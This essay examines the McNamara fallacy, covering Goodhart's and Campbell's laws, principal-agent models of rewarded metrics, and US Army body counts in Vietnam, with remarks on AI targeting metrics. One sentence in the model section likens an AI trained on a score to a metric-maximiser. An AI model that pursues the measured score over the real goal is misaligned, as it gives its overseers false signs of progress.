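# Body counts, the McNamara fallacy and the judging of military AI by what can be counted

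## What the McNamara fallacy is and how militaries measure progress

The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of judging an undertaking by what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or absent. It is named after Robert S. McNamara, the US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s. During the Vietnam War, the United States judged its progress largely by numbers, most famously the body count (the reported number of enemy dead), but also security scores for South Vietnamese hamlets. These numbers often improved when the war was not going any better.

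Armed forces now use AI to find and rank targets, and they report the results in numbers, as the US military did in Vietnam. Whether lessons from Vietnam apply to the new numbers depends on what went wrong with the old ones, and the term "McNamara fallacy" is used loosely for several different faults.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The phrase comes from Daniel Yankelovich (1924–2017), an American social scientist who founded a marketing and research firm. He used it in October 1971 in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York, and the magazine *Sales Management* printed a version on 15 November under the title "Interpreting the New Life Styles". The passage, which Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces, describes what happens when a manager applies a sound method too literally:

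1. The manager measures whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no quarrel with this "as far as it goes".
2. The manager disregards what cannot be measured, or else gives it "an arbitrary quantitative value". Yankelovich called this artificial and misleading.
3. The manager presumes that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. The manager concludes that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

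In step two, a manager can either leave something out or replace it with an invented number. The invented number is harder to spot than an omission because it appears in a table beside real ones. Steps three and four concern belief, because someone who left a thing out to get on with the work now forgets having done so.

Yankelovich was speaking to salespeople and used the Ford Motor Company as his example. *The McNamara Fallacy*, Jono's article for the newsletter Sketchplanations, retells it. Yankelovich had worked with Ford when McNamara was there and had given the company research that combined statistics with findings about what small cars meant to people. As Ford assessed the research, it dropped the findings about meaning and kept the numerical and demographic data, which were less significant. Yankelovich still praised McNamara as "a brilliant and dedicated man", and he thought business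 and government had been right to admire the method's strengths.

Yankelovich took the name from what he had seen at Ford, but he also believed that the same approach had led the United States to defeat in Vietnam. He gave the speech in 1971, while American troops were still fighting there, though some reprintings date the passage to 1972 and place it after the war. *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry* (Kelleher, 2021) credits Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat* with bringing the phrase to a wider public, by which time it had long been used outside the car industry. Yankelovich may well have been right about Vietnam, but the small-car research is evidence about a car company, so the case about the war has to rest on the war's own records.

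### McNamara and a war without front lines

McNamara studied at the University of California and at Harvard Business School, where he joined the faculty. During the Second World War he analysed the efficiency of American bombers, according to the Wilson Center's *McNamara, Robert S*. This work was part of a practice called statistical control, or "stat control". A New York Review of Books review of Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara says the practice was meant to choose the most effective equipment for a particular situation and to place its officers throughout an organisation so that leaders could count on "an honest flow of data". People in the field have reasons to report what their superiors hope to hear, and the officers were there to correct for that.

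After the war, the group's leader, Charles Thornton, took his team of ten to Ford. McNamara started there in 1946 as manager of planning and financial analysis and became president on 9 November 1960, the day after John F. Kennedy won the presidential election. Kennedy first offered the post of defence secretary to Robert Lovett, who declined it and recommended McNamara. According to the US Department of Defense's *Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara held the post from 21 January 1961 to 29 February 1968.

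Accounts of McNamara's years at Ford disagree. The Wilson Center biography gives him substantial credit for the company's postwar expansion. Time describes a mania for saving fractions of a penny on lug bolts and blames his management by numbers for Ford's eventual loss of global dominance. That seems too much to blame on one executive who left in 1960. *The Outsider*, in Invention & Technology, reports that Ford's paint-drying ovens dated from the Model T and were too small for the cars of the 1950s. McNamara did not want to pay for new ovens, so he suggested building each car in two pieces, painting them and then welding them together, which would look like a saving on a cost sheet. Abraham Zaleznik of Harvard wrote that "his mantra was measurement" (quoted in Klein 2008, *McNamara on Management*).

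Progress in Vietnam was unusually hard to measure. In the Second World War, capturing territory and killing enemy soldiers led to victory, as HistoryNet notes in its review of *No Sure Victory*, in which the historian and army colonel Gregory Daddis studies how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam. A commander in 1944 could follow the war on a map. In South Vietnam, the United States was trying to preserve a government that nominally already held the contested ground. Guerrillas could leave a valley when a battalion arrived and return when it left, so commanders could learn very little from a map. Washington still wanted to know whether it was winning, and officers on short tours wanted results to show for them, so the army devised other measures of progress.

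Counting the dead was one measure of progress. The rationale was that the army was pursuing a strategy of attrition, which means killing or wounding enemy forces faster than they can be replaced. Daddis concludes that the army's system of assessment mistook effort for progress. He had a practical reason to study this, because his research group at West Point was advising on how to measure progress in Iraq.

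One anecdote illustrates Yankelovich's second step. In early 1962 McNamara was listing measures for tracking the war in Vietnam. Edward Lansdale, an air force brigadier general with long experience of the country, told him that the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and remarked sarcastically that he could not measure that. Rufus Phillips, who had worked under Lansdale, tells the story in his memoir *Why Vietnam Matters*. It was published in 2008, 46 years after the events, so the details deserve some caution.

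*The War in Numbers* describes McNamara's startling memory for statistics and his eagerness for briefings full of them, but suggests that the US military would probably not have been much less statistical without him. Officers supplied the figures willingly, and their briefings stayed heavily numerical long after he had gone. The chapter also notes that nearly all the surviving statistics come from the US government. South Vietnam published few, and the communist side published few in any detail during or after the war.

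### From shells fired to a secure district

Analysts who assess programmes of any kind distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are resources and effort, such as money, ammunition and hours flown. Outputs are what a unit or system produces, such as strikes, kills or proposed targets. Outcomes are the changes in the war that the outputs are meant to bring about.

In an invented example, an artillery battery shells suspected guerrilla positions in a district. In one month it fires 2,000 shells, and patrols report 40 enemy dead. The government wants the district secure, which might mean that its officials can sleep in the villages and farmers no longer pay taxes to the guerrillas. The shells are the input, the reported dead are the output, and security is the outcome.

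Each step in this chain depends on an assumption. Shells kill guerrillas only if they land where the guerrillas are. Those deaths improve security only if the guerrillas lose people faster than they gain them. If 40 guerrillas die in a month and 45 recruits and reinforcements arrive, the force grows by five, even though the month produced a good report. Planners in Vietnam called the point at which losses overtake gains the crossover point. The shelling that kills guerrillas can also bring them recruits, because a farmer whose relatives it kills may join them. Even a shrinking guerrilla force brings security only if security depends on the size of that force. If the villagers' real grievance is a corrupt district chief, they may go on hiding and feeding the guerrillas who remain.

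The figures also get harder to collect further along the chain. The battery's log records exactly how many shells it fired, but someone has to walk the ground to count the dead. Security depends on what villagers do at night, and an outsider may need months to learn that. A headquarters that wants a figure every week will therefore tend to get one from near the start of the chain. Jono similarly notes that tons of explosive dropped are easier to measure than the capabilities they destroyed.

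A proxy measure is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well; a doctor who takes a temperature is using one. A proxy is as good as its link to the quantity that matters, and that link can hold in one setting and fail in another. Ground captured was a decent proxy for victory in France in 1944.

Military planners also distinguish measures of performance, which record how well a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the task brought the intended result nearer. For the battery, the share of shells that landed within 100 metres of the aiming point is a measure of performance, while a fall in the number of villages paying guerrilla taxes is a measure of effectiveness. Forty enemy dead is a measure of performance if the battery's orders were to kill guerrillas. It becomes a measure of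 effectiveness only if the commander has reason to think that deaths at that rate make the district safer. Much of the argument over Vietnam concerns measures of performance that were reported, knowingly or not, as measures of effectiveness.

Even a good outcome figure needs to be compared with what would have happened anyway. A reader's comment beneath Jono's article illustrates this with a training course. A programme evaluator could count the graduates, the graduates who have jobs, or how many more people found jobs than would have without the course. Only the last measures the course's effect. Likewise, the invented district might turn quiet because the guerrillas had moved to the next one, or because it was harvest time.

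### Three failures under one name

Critics who invoke the McNamara fallacy may mean that a number was false, that it was true but irrelevant, or that rewarding it changed how people behaved. Proving one of these often doesn't prove the others, and the three problems need different solutions.

The simplest case is a false number. The battery reports 40 dead guerrillas when there were 20, or when 15 of the 40 were farmers. The error can come from accidental double counting, guesswork from the air or lying. Many American officers believed that the body count in Vietnam was inflated. Showing that a count is false requires an independent count, and better observation can reduce the error.

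An accurate body count can still fail to measure progress. If 40 guerrillas did die but the district is no safer, more accurate counting would not help. Yankelovich's four steps mainly describe this failure, and they don't mention lying or bonuses. It is also the hardest failure to demonstrate, because the critic needs evidence about something nobody measured. According to a piece in the literary magazine VQR about an American colonel in Saigon, indicators with no direct bearing on combat were "probably more important in many respects", because they reflected the people and policies that controlled events on the battlefield. The historian Michael Beschloss, in a passage quoted by the Belfer Center, went further and argued that McNamara's penchant for numbers led him to underestimate the determination of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. That causal claim is difficult to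 establish, since people also underestimate their enemies for reasons unrelated to statistics. But McNamara later listed "profound ignorance" of Vietnamese history, culture and politics among the causes of the mistake, and a count of enemy dead provides no information about those subjects.

Rewards create a different problem, because they can change the conduct that the number was supposed to record. If the battery commander's promotion depends on the count, he has a reason to shell places that yield bodies and to neglect the road that the district's farmers need. Patrols have a reason to shoot at anyone who runs. All 40 deaths may be real and correctly reported, and the district may still be worse off than if nobody had been counting. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Rewards can also lead to false reports,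 since inventing 20 deaths is easier than killing 20 people. A bad count alone could have come from confusion, so to show that a reward had an effect, an investigator needs to compare units or periods in which the stakes differed.

Reports on military AI now cite outputs of this type as signs of success. The figures for the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-supported software for finding, ranking and passing on targets, include strikes that the software supported and target nominations, which are proposals to consider something for attack. Ukraine's ePoints scheme gives units points for verified hits, and the units exchange those points for equipment. A verified hit corresponds roughly to the battery's 40 reported dead. A target nomination comes earlier, before anyone has fired.

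## How rewarding a measure changes what it shows

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy, where Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, encountered the problem in the 1970s. Later economists worked out mathematically how an organisation should choose what to reward, and Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore have done the same for armies at war.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, which can be measured in several ways. Each country tended to pick the measure that had followed national income most steadily. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls Britain's experience with its new system after 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an account that a central-banking blog reposted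 as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway. But he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had targeted.

Goodhart summed this up at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when he remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant it as a joke and had no theory behind it. He notes in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for the line than for his academic articles. Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version, about a measure that becomes a target, in 1997. Goodhart's original is more exact about what fails, which is the link between the number and the aim. A bank can count the money supply perfectly and still find that it no longer predicts inflation.

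Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar law in the mid-1970s by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator corrupts the activity it is meant to monitor. Police clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that a force solves) illustrate both effects. A force can raise its rate by recording a complaint only after it has solved the crime, which makes the rate unreliable. In some American jurisdictions, a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed, because his confessions improved the rate. This corrupted the justice system by giving less punishment to people who admitted to more crimes.

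Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His most telling example came from Chicago, where people distrusted the voting returns, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted the census, which had few precautions. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had hardly used the census for anything. He also cited the body count, which he said the military had introduced as a cautious replacement for unbelievable estimates of enemy losses.

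### When no bonus is better than a bonus

A reward can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using a model in which an agent acts for a principal, who sets the goal. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The usual economic models of the time gave the agent only one task, so they could not represent this shift of effort between tasks.

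Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home-repair contractor to show that the best bonus can be zero. The contractor divides his effort between workmanship and finishing on time, and only the second can be measured. He will do some work without a bonus because some work is pleasant. A job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time.

On a fixed wage, the contractor does his usual amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it between workmanship and speed, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. With a bonus for punctuality, he earns more for every hour he moves from workmanship to speed, with no extra effort, so he moves all of them and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would make him neglect the deadline instead. The fixed wage is therefore best for the homeowner, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

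In the more general case, with one measurable task and one unmeasurable one, the best rate of bonus for the measurable task is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. The C terms describe the agent's costs, and C₁₂ is positive if working on one task makes the other harder. The denominator reduces the bonus more when the agent is more averse to risk (r) or the measure is noisier (σ²). Suppose that B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. The numerator is then 4 − 3 = 1, a quarter of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If B₂ were 10, the best bonus would be negative. If working on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

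For an officer who has to kill guerrillas and also win villagers' trust, the formula's result depends on whether the two jobs compete. They do if every patrol sent into the jungle leaves one fewer for the villages. They might help each other if hunting guerrillas brought patrols into friendly contact with farmers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another. This works for basic arithmetic and creative writing, which two teachers can teach at different hours, but it works less well when one unit is shelling the people whose trust another unit is trying to win.

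Some commercial evidence fits their result. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties. Managers of company-owned branches, which are otherwise very similar, typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. One would expect this difference if the companies feared that bonuses would lead managers to neglect things that are hard to measure.

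### The soldier's way home

In an army, the strongest reward may be going home rather than pay. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, start from a 1975 article by Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which compares American soldiers in two wars. Soldiers in both wars wanted to go home. In the Second World War, the army drafted them for the duration, so they had a personal stake in winning because victory would send them home. In Vietnam, they went home after a one-year tour whether or not their side was winning, so their personal stake was in reaching the end of the tour.

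The contrast is memorable but incomplete. The US Army grew from 269,023 soldiers before the Second World War to 8,266,373 by its end, so no private could noticeably shorten the war by fighting harder, and one who left the fighting to others would go home just as soon. A soldier who only wanted to survive his year in Vietnam had a reason to avoid the enemy rather than chase a body count. Explaining a scramble for bodies therefore requires a reward for them, such as promotion for the officer who reports them.

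Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, object to Kerr on other grounds. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then be sensible to reward one and hope for the other. Kerr wanted an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", because the rewards would produce the right behaviour. Boettger and Greer would rather rely on teaching and training to produce good people, and think no organisation can do without them. Armies do depend on this to some extent, since they don't pay soldiers a bonus for each farmer they spare.

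### A war that the principal cannot see

Blanken and Lepore turn Kerr's contrast into a formal model. The principal is the political and military leadership, in the American case the president and his senior advisers. The agent is the force in the field, which chooses an action, *a*, such as how to divide its resources between air strikes and development projects. The state of the world, *ω*, covers everything else that matters, including the strength of the enemy. True success is a function of both, v(a, ω).

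The agent observes the state before it acts, but the principal cannot observe the state, the action or the success. The principal sees only the value of a metric, p(a, ω), and keeps fighting until it is certain that success has reached a set level.

An agent is either aligned, choosing the action that makes v largest and ignoring the metric, or a metric-maximiser, choosing the action that makes p largest. Developers train an AI model to do roughly the latter when they train it on a score. An army may be a metric-maximiser because it is rewarded for something other than victory, or because it wants to win but has no idea what winning requires, and so relies on the number it has.

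Blanken and Lepore assume that the agent uses all the resources it has. A reward therefore only has to direct the agent's effort, not increase it, so even a very small one is enough. They have in mind medals, unit citations, promotions and good postings.

In this model, a metric is informative if the principal can infer what happened from the reading, and it creates good incentives if the agent gets a higher reading by doing the right thing. Blanken and Lepore show with a small example that a metric can be excellent in one respect and useless in the other.

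The enemy is either weak (state 0) or strong (state 1), and the army can attack directly (action 0) or indirectly (action 1). The true values, written as v(action, state), are v(0,0) = 20, v(0,1) = 2, v(1,0) = 0 and v(1,1) = 5. The army should therefore attack a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly. The principal will end the war only if it is sure that the value is at least 10. The table shows how a metric-maximising army behaves under three metrics if the principal knows that the army maximises the metric.

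| Metric | Enemy | Reading for direct attack | Reading for indirect attack | What the army does | True value | What the principal learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 1 | 0 | Direct (right) | 20 | Reading is 1, so the value is 20 or 5 |
| 1 | Strong | 0 | 1 | Indirect (right) | 5 | Reading is 1, so the value is 20 or 5 |
| 2 | Weak | 0 | 1 | Indirect (wrong) | 0 | Reading is 1, so the enemy is weak and the value is 0 |
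| 2 | Strong | 2 | 1 | Direct (wrong) | 2 | Reading is 2, so the enemy is strong and the value is 2 |
| 3 | Weak | 2 | 0 | Direct (right) | 20 | Reading is 2, so the value is 20 and the war is won |
| 3 | Strong | 1 | 1 | Either | 2 or 5 | Reading is 1, so the enemy is strong and the value is 2 or 5 |

Against a strong enemy, nothing the army does reaches 10, so the war continues under every metric. Against a weak enemy, the army wins under metric 1, but the principal never finds out, so the war goes on. Under metric 2, the principal knows exactly what is happening, but the army fails. Metric 3 is the only one of the three under which a winnable war ends, though it is imperfect because it gives the army no reason to choose the better attack on a strong enemy.

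### Balancing information against incentives

Better metrics cost money and staff time, so the principal has to decide which property to pay for. Blanken and Lepore simplify by describing each metric with two numbers: *x* for the information it gives and *y* for the quality of its incentives. The principal believes with probability μ that the agent is aligned, and chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

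U(x, y) = μ[V₀ − Φ₀(x)] + (1 − μ)[V₁(y) − Φ₁(x, y)] − C(x + y)

V₀ is the success that the principal expects now from an aligned agent, and no metric can improve it. V₁(y) is the success it expects from a metric-maximiser, and this rises as the incentives improve. Φ₀ and Φ₁ are the future costs of continuing the war with an aligned agent and with a metric-maximiser. Information lowers both, because a well-informed principal uses its forces better and recognises victory sooner. C is the cost of the metric, which rises at an increasing rate as *x* and *y* grow.

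At the best choice, a little more information must be worth exactly what it costs, and so must a little more incentive. Setting the derivatives of U with respect to *x* and *y* to zero gives two conditions:

−μΦ₀′(x) − (1 − μ)∂Φ₁/∂x = C′(x + y)

(1 − μ)[V₁′(y) − ∂Φ₁/∂y] = C′(x + y)

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides, the marginal value of information and the marginal value of incentives, must be equal.

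The whole incentive term is multiplied by 1 − μ, because better incentives help only if the agent is a metric-maximiser. Blanken and Lepore assume that extra information is equally useful with either type of agent, so a principal who is certain the agent is aligned should spend everything on information. If the agent is a metric-maximiser but the principal thinks it may be aligned, the principal spends too little on incentives. This lowers the marginal cost of information, so the principal also buys too much of it.

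An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. When a principal has x units of information and y units of incentives, another unit of information is worth 10 − x, another unit of incentives is worth 10 − y against a known metric-maximiser, and another unit of either costs x + y. A principal who knows the agent is a metric-maximiser chooses 3⅓ units of each. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the agent is aligned, it chooses 4 units of information and 2 of incentives. At even odds, it chooses 5 units of information and no incentives. The principal's uncertainty alone removes the incentives, since the agent is the same in every case.

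### Why victory looks nearer than it is

Misjudging the agent also makes the principal too optimistic, even if the metric stays the same. Suppose villagers in a district may or may not be passing on information about guerrillas, and a unit can spend its month protecting villages or pursuing a high body count. Protecting villages incidentally kills 40 guerrillas if the villagers are talking and 20 if they are not. Pursuing a high body count kills 60 if they are talking and 40 if they are not.

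Headquarters receives a report of 40 dead. An aligned unit would have reached that count by protecting villages whose people were helping, which is worth, say, 12 to the government. A metric-maximising unit would have reached it by hunting through silent villages, which is worth 3. If headquarters gives even odds to each explanation, it expects a value of 7.5, but the true value is 3 if the unit is a metric-maximiser.

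The error runs towards optimism because someone who pushes a number up can reach a given reading in worse conditions than someone who leaves it alone. A 70% mark from pupils who have seen the test questions is worse news than 70% from pupils who haven't. In Blanken and Lepore's notation, with ρ for the reading,

E[v | ρ] = μE[v | ρ, aligned] + (1 − μ)E[v | ρ, metric-maximiser]

The aligned term is the larger one, so any belief above zero that the agent is aligned raises the estimate above the truth.

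Blanken and Lepore's proof requires that the metric's incentives be imperfect and that, for any given action, conditions that raise the metric also raise true success. The proof is most secure when conditions can be ranked from bad to good whatever the army does. The ranking is less clear in the earlier example, where a strong enemy is bad for a direct attack but good for an indirect one. They also assume that the reading doesn't change the principal's opinion of the agent. In practice, a surprisingly high body count might make headquarters suspect that someone was trying to raise the count. That suspicion would reduce the error but wouldn't remove it unless headquarters was certain.

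### The Second World War, Vietnam and Afghanistan

Blanken and Lepore treat the American army of the Second World War as an aligned agent whose leaders knew it was aligned. Soldiers had the incentive that Kerr described, and officers had learned between the wars that victory meant destroying the enemy's forces with superior resources. In 1944 General George Patton told his troops to "inflict the maximum amount of wound, death, and destruction" in the shortest time. Curtis LeMay, whose bombers burned 63 Japanese cities, later became Air Force chief of staff. In Blanken and Lepore's account, leaders in Washington could concentrate on gathering information because they didn't need metrics to motivate anyone.

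Patton's speech is equally good evidence for an officer who only maximises a metric, provided the metric suits the war. If destroying enemy forces wins the war, an officer who cares only about destruction behaves just like one who cares about winning. Under metric 1 in the table, an aligned army and a metric-maximising one make identical choices. The success of 1945 may therefore be better evidence of how well destruction worked as a measure in that war than of the motives of the people who carried it out.

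The aim in Vietnam was a South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own, and killing was only part of what that required. Blanken and Lepore argue that the body count encouraged so much killing and destruction that it worked against this aim. They also argue that Washington read the counts too hopefully because it was unsure what kind of agent it had. This plausibly explains both the violence and the optimism. However, they decided where the war fit in the model after they knew its outcome, so Vietnam illustrates the model without testing it.

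Blanken and Lepore wrote the paper during the war in Afghanistan, when people who complained about assessment usually blamed a lack of information. Michael Flynn and colleagues had written in 2010 that, eight years into the war, American intelligence could not answer fundamental questions about the country. Blanken and Lepore replied that the debate had neglected incentives entirely. They thought the more basic problem was that American leaders could not explain how military activity affected Afghanistan, and they predicted that the search for good metrics would keep failing until someone could.

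That diagnosis goes beyond their equations. The principal in the model chooses *y* as if it could recognise good incentives, which requires knowing which actions lead to success. The leadership did not know this, so spending more on *y* would not have helped.

### Where the assumptions strain

Treating an army as one agent hides most of the places where a number can go wrong. A division commander is an agent to Washington and a principal to his battalions, and a battalion commander is likewise a principal to his companies. The services also compete for budgets, which gives each a reason to favour figures that support its own share. But a principal with many agents can check them against one another, and these checks are most useful when the agent reporting has nothing to gain from his neighbour's figures. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) develops a formal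 theory of when leaders can use some subordinates' information to assess others, and applies it to American commanders in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

The assumption that nobody shirks is based on the idea of a professional officer who isn't motivated by money. It fits generals better than Kerr's draftee, who is waiting for his tour to end. If soldiers can avoid patrols, a reward has to motivate them to make an effort as well as direct that effort, and a token medal may no longer be enough. Shirking could even reduce the effects of a bad metric, because a platoon that hides from the enemy kills few people, whether enemy fighters or civilians.

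The model does not include lying. The body count depends only on what the army did and the conditions it faced, so an officer can raise it by killing more people but not by writing down a larger number. Every distortion that Blanken and Lepore derive therefore occurs even when reports are honest. False reports would make the information worse, but they might also spare some lives, since officers could invent deaths instead of causing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how an economist could include lying. If manipulating the measure wastes effort, the principal should set the reward to balance that waste against the genuine work the reward encourages.

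Blanken and Lepore's simplified equations have a related weakness. They treat *x* and *y* as independent, so a metric's incentives never affect how informative its readings are. This conflicts with Campbell's law and with Blanken and Lepore's own discussion of Vietnam, where they argue that chasing the body count made it less informative.

Finally, the metric in the model stays fixed and the agent understands it from the start. A real headquarters that learned from metric 2 in the table that the enemy was weak could order a direct attack or adopt a different metric. Agents also learn, and *Performance measurement and information production* models agents who spend too much effort finding out how their actions affect the measure and then use this knowledge to game it. A measure may therefore work in its first year and fail in its third, even if its definition stays the same.

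The principal may not want the truth, either, because a metric that makes victory look near can serve its aims. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success. Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory* that political leaders have used performance measurements to show progress to the media and the public, while military commands have used them partly to evade political interference.

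## What records and officers say about the body count in Vietnam

The US Army counted bodies in Vietnam because its strategy depended on how fast the enemy was losing men. The Army's records and its officers' later accounts are the best evidence of how the count worked and how much it misled the people who used it.

### Attrition and the crossover point

In February 1966, President Lyndon Johnson met South Vietnam's leaders in Honolulu. There, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, set goals for General William Westmoreland, head of the US military command in South Vietnam (MACV). *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) lists them. Westmoreland was to increase the population living in secure areas by 10%, the critical roads and railways open for use by 20% and the destruction of enemy base areas by 30%. He was also to pacify another 235,000 people and, by the end of the year, inflict losses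 as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland ranked this last goal, known as the crossover point, above the others.

Westmoreland explained his priorities by comparing South Vietnam to a house. Guerrillas and political organisers were termites in the foundations, and the enemy's regular units were "bully boys" waiting nearby with crowbars. American troops would keep the bully boys away while the South Vietnamese dealt with the termites. This made sense because a village militia could not stop a regiment, but it put killing first, so the Americans had to know how many enemy soldiers they had killed. His intelligence chief wrote, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." MACV decided to call its system for tracking the Honolulu goals Project Coon Skin, because Johnson had talked of counting coonskins on the wall.

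In practice, pacification often did not follow the killing. In early 1966 the 1st Cavalry Division spent 41 days fighting in the coastal province of Binh Dinh and reported 1,342 enemy dead. One of its brigades reported a kill ratio of 40 enemy for each American. The fighting destroyed 15 hamlets. The American general in charge of the area told a correspondent that neither he nor his South Vietnamese counterpart had troops to spare for pacification. When the division left, the Viet Cong moved back in. MACV's report for March listed a 17% rise in Viet Cong killed but described the enemy's strength as "largely undiminished".

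### From a firefight to Washington

The count usually began with the infantrymen who held the ground after a fight. Under MACV's 1966 rules, they could report a confirmed kill only if they had counted a body, and the dead person had to be a man of fighting age or anyone else, male or female, they knew had carried arms. They were not allowed to report probable kills. Observers in aircraft were supposed to follow the same standard.

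Civilians could be counted as enemy dead even if everyone obeyed these rules, because a man of fighting age did not have to be armed to be included. A patrol that shot a 25-year-old farmer could report him as an enemy soldier without lying. Many units went further and counted everyone who died in an engagement as Viet Cong.

Counting was also physically difficult. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so two units could count the same one. After an artillery strike in the Central Highlands, an officer trying to supervise a count found limbs and heads scattered over a wide area. Where bodies were in pieces, a unit might be allowed to count canteens instead. The 1st Infantry Division's account of a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966 listed 199 enemy killed and another 300 estimated from the air. One cavalry officer recalled supplying figures "by guess and by golly" when his superiors wanted them for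 casualties nobody could count.

Headquarters sometimes announced a body count before it had one from the field. In late 1965 the enemy besieged a Special Forces camp in Pleiku province for nine days. When the siege lifted, MACV's chief of staff insisted on an immediate body count for a briefing. Major Charles Beckwith, who commanded the camp, replied that his men had not even been outside the wire. By the time he reported a careful count of 40 enemy casualties, headquarters in Saigon had wrongly announced five times as many.

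Other officers had reasons to be less scrupulous. The 25th Infantry Division ran a "Best of the Pack" contest among its platoons. A platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured machine gun or other crew-served weapon and 200 for a tactical radio. It lost 500 for each American killed. The division rewarded possible kills even though MACV had told units not to report probable ones. The penalty gave platoon leaders a good reason to protect their men, but a platoon that lost a man needed 50 possible bodies to make up the points.

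The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, whose civilian analysts worked for McNamara, saw a similar incentive throughout the Army to exaggerate enemy losses. Nobody punished a unit for overstating them, but a low figure could lead to sharp questions about why so many Americans had died for so little. Decorations and rest leave could also depend on the figures.

Officers in field commands also had little time to make a reputation, since they generally served six or twelve months, too short to show results in a village. A brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division congratulated a battalion commander on killing 97 North Vietnamese while losing eight of his own men. The commander of the 4th Infantry Division told his subordinates that, as a rule, a unit that fought without getting a body count was not pushing hard enough. Junior officers told the Army's 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism*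 that superiors had set them quotas and sent them back to recount until the count was high enough.

Colonel Donald Siebert's experience suggests that commanders could feel pressure over body counts even when no superior threatened them. He commanded a brigade in the 9th Infantry Division and said that his general did not put undue emphasis on body counts. When his brigade reported low numbers, Siebert still reviewed its tactics, caution and intelligence to find out what was wrong. He concluded that his battalions were doing their job, which was local security, and that the enemy was avoiding them.

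MACV staff tended to accept incoming estimates of enemy killed with few further questions. The main check came from the Systems Analysis office, whose own estimates were 29% below MACV's for 1966 and 34% below for 1967. The office's analysts could not tell how much of the gap came from double counting, dishonesty or civilians counted as enemy.

Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the totals were more accurate than this, probably no more than 15 or 20% off. His reason is that the largest share came from artillery and bombing, where officers assessed the damage more cautiously than small patrols did. The accounts of scattered limbs and borrowed canteens make that hard to accept as a general rule, but Westmoreland also cited detailed studies that found the counts, if anything, too low.

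Postwar figures leave the accuracy of the body count uncertain. The official American total was 950,765 communist troops killed from 1965 to 1974, which Defense Department officials thought should be cut by 30%. Vietnam's defence ministry later reported 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, a third of them outside combat, and more than 300,000 soldiers are still missing. Compared with the ministry's combat deaths alone, about 566,000, the American total looks two-thirds too high. If the missing all died in combat and are not already included in the ministry's figure, the American total is only about 10% too high. Even if the totals matched, the reports behind them could still be wrong, because civilians counted as soldiers could offset dead soldiers whose comrades had carried them away.

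### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Douglas Kinnard worked with body counts as chief of operations analysis on MACV's operations staff in 1966–67. He served in Vietnam again from 1969, retired as a brigadier general and took a doctorate in politics. He once overheard a senior general discussing the body count with an ambitious brigade commander. The commander said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find. Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), repeats the story from an oral history.

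In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity and published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. Frank Jones of the US Army War College gives the response rate as 64%, or about 111 generals. The bookseller World of Books gives 67% in its description of the book.

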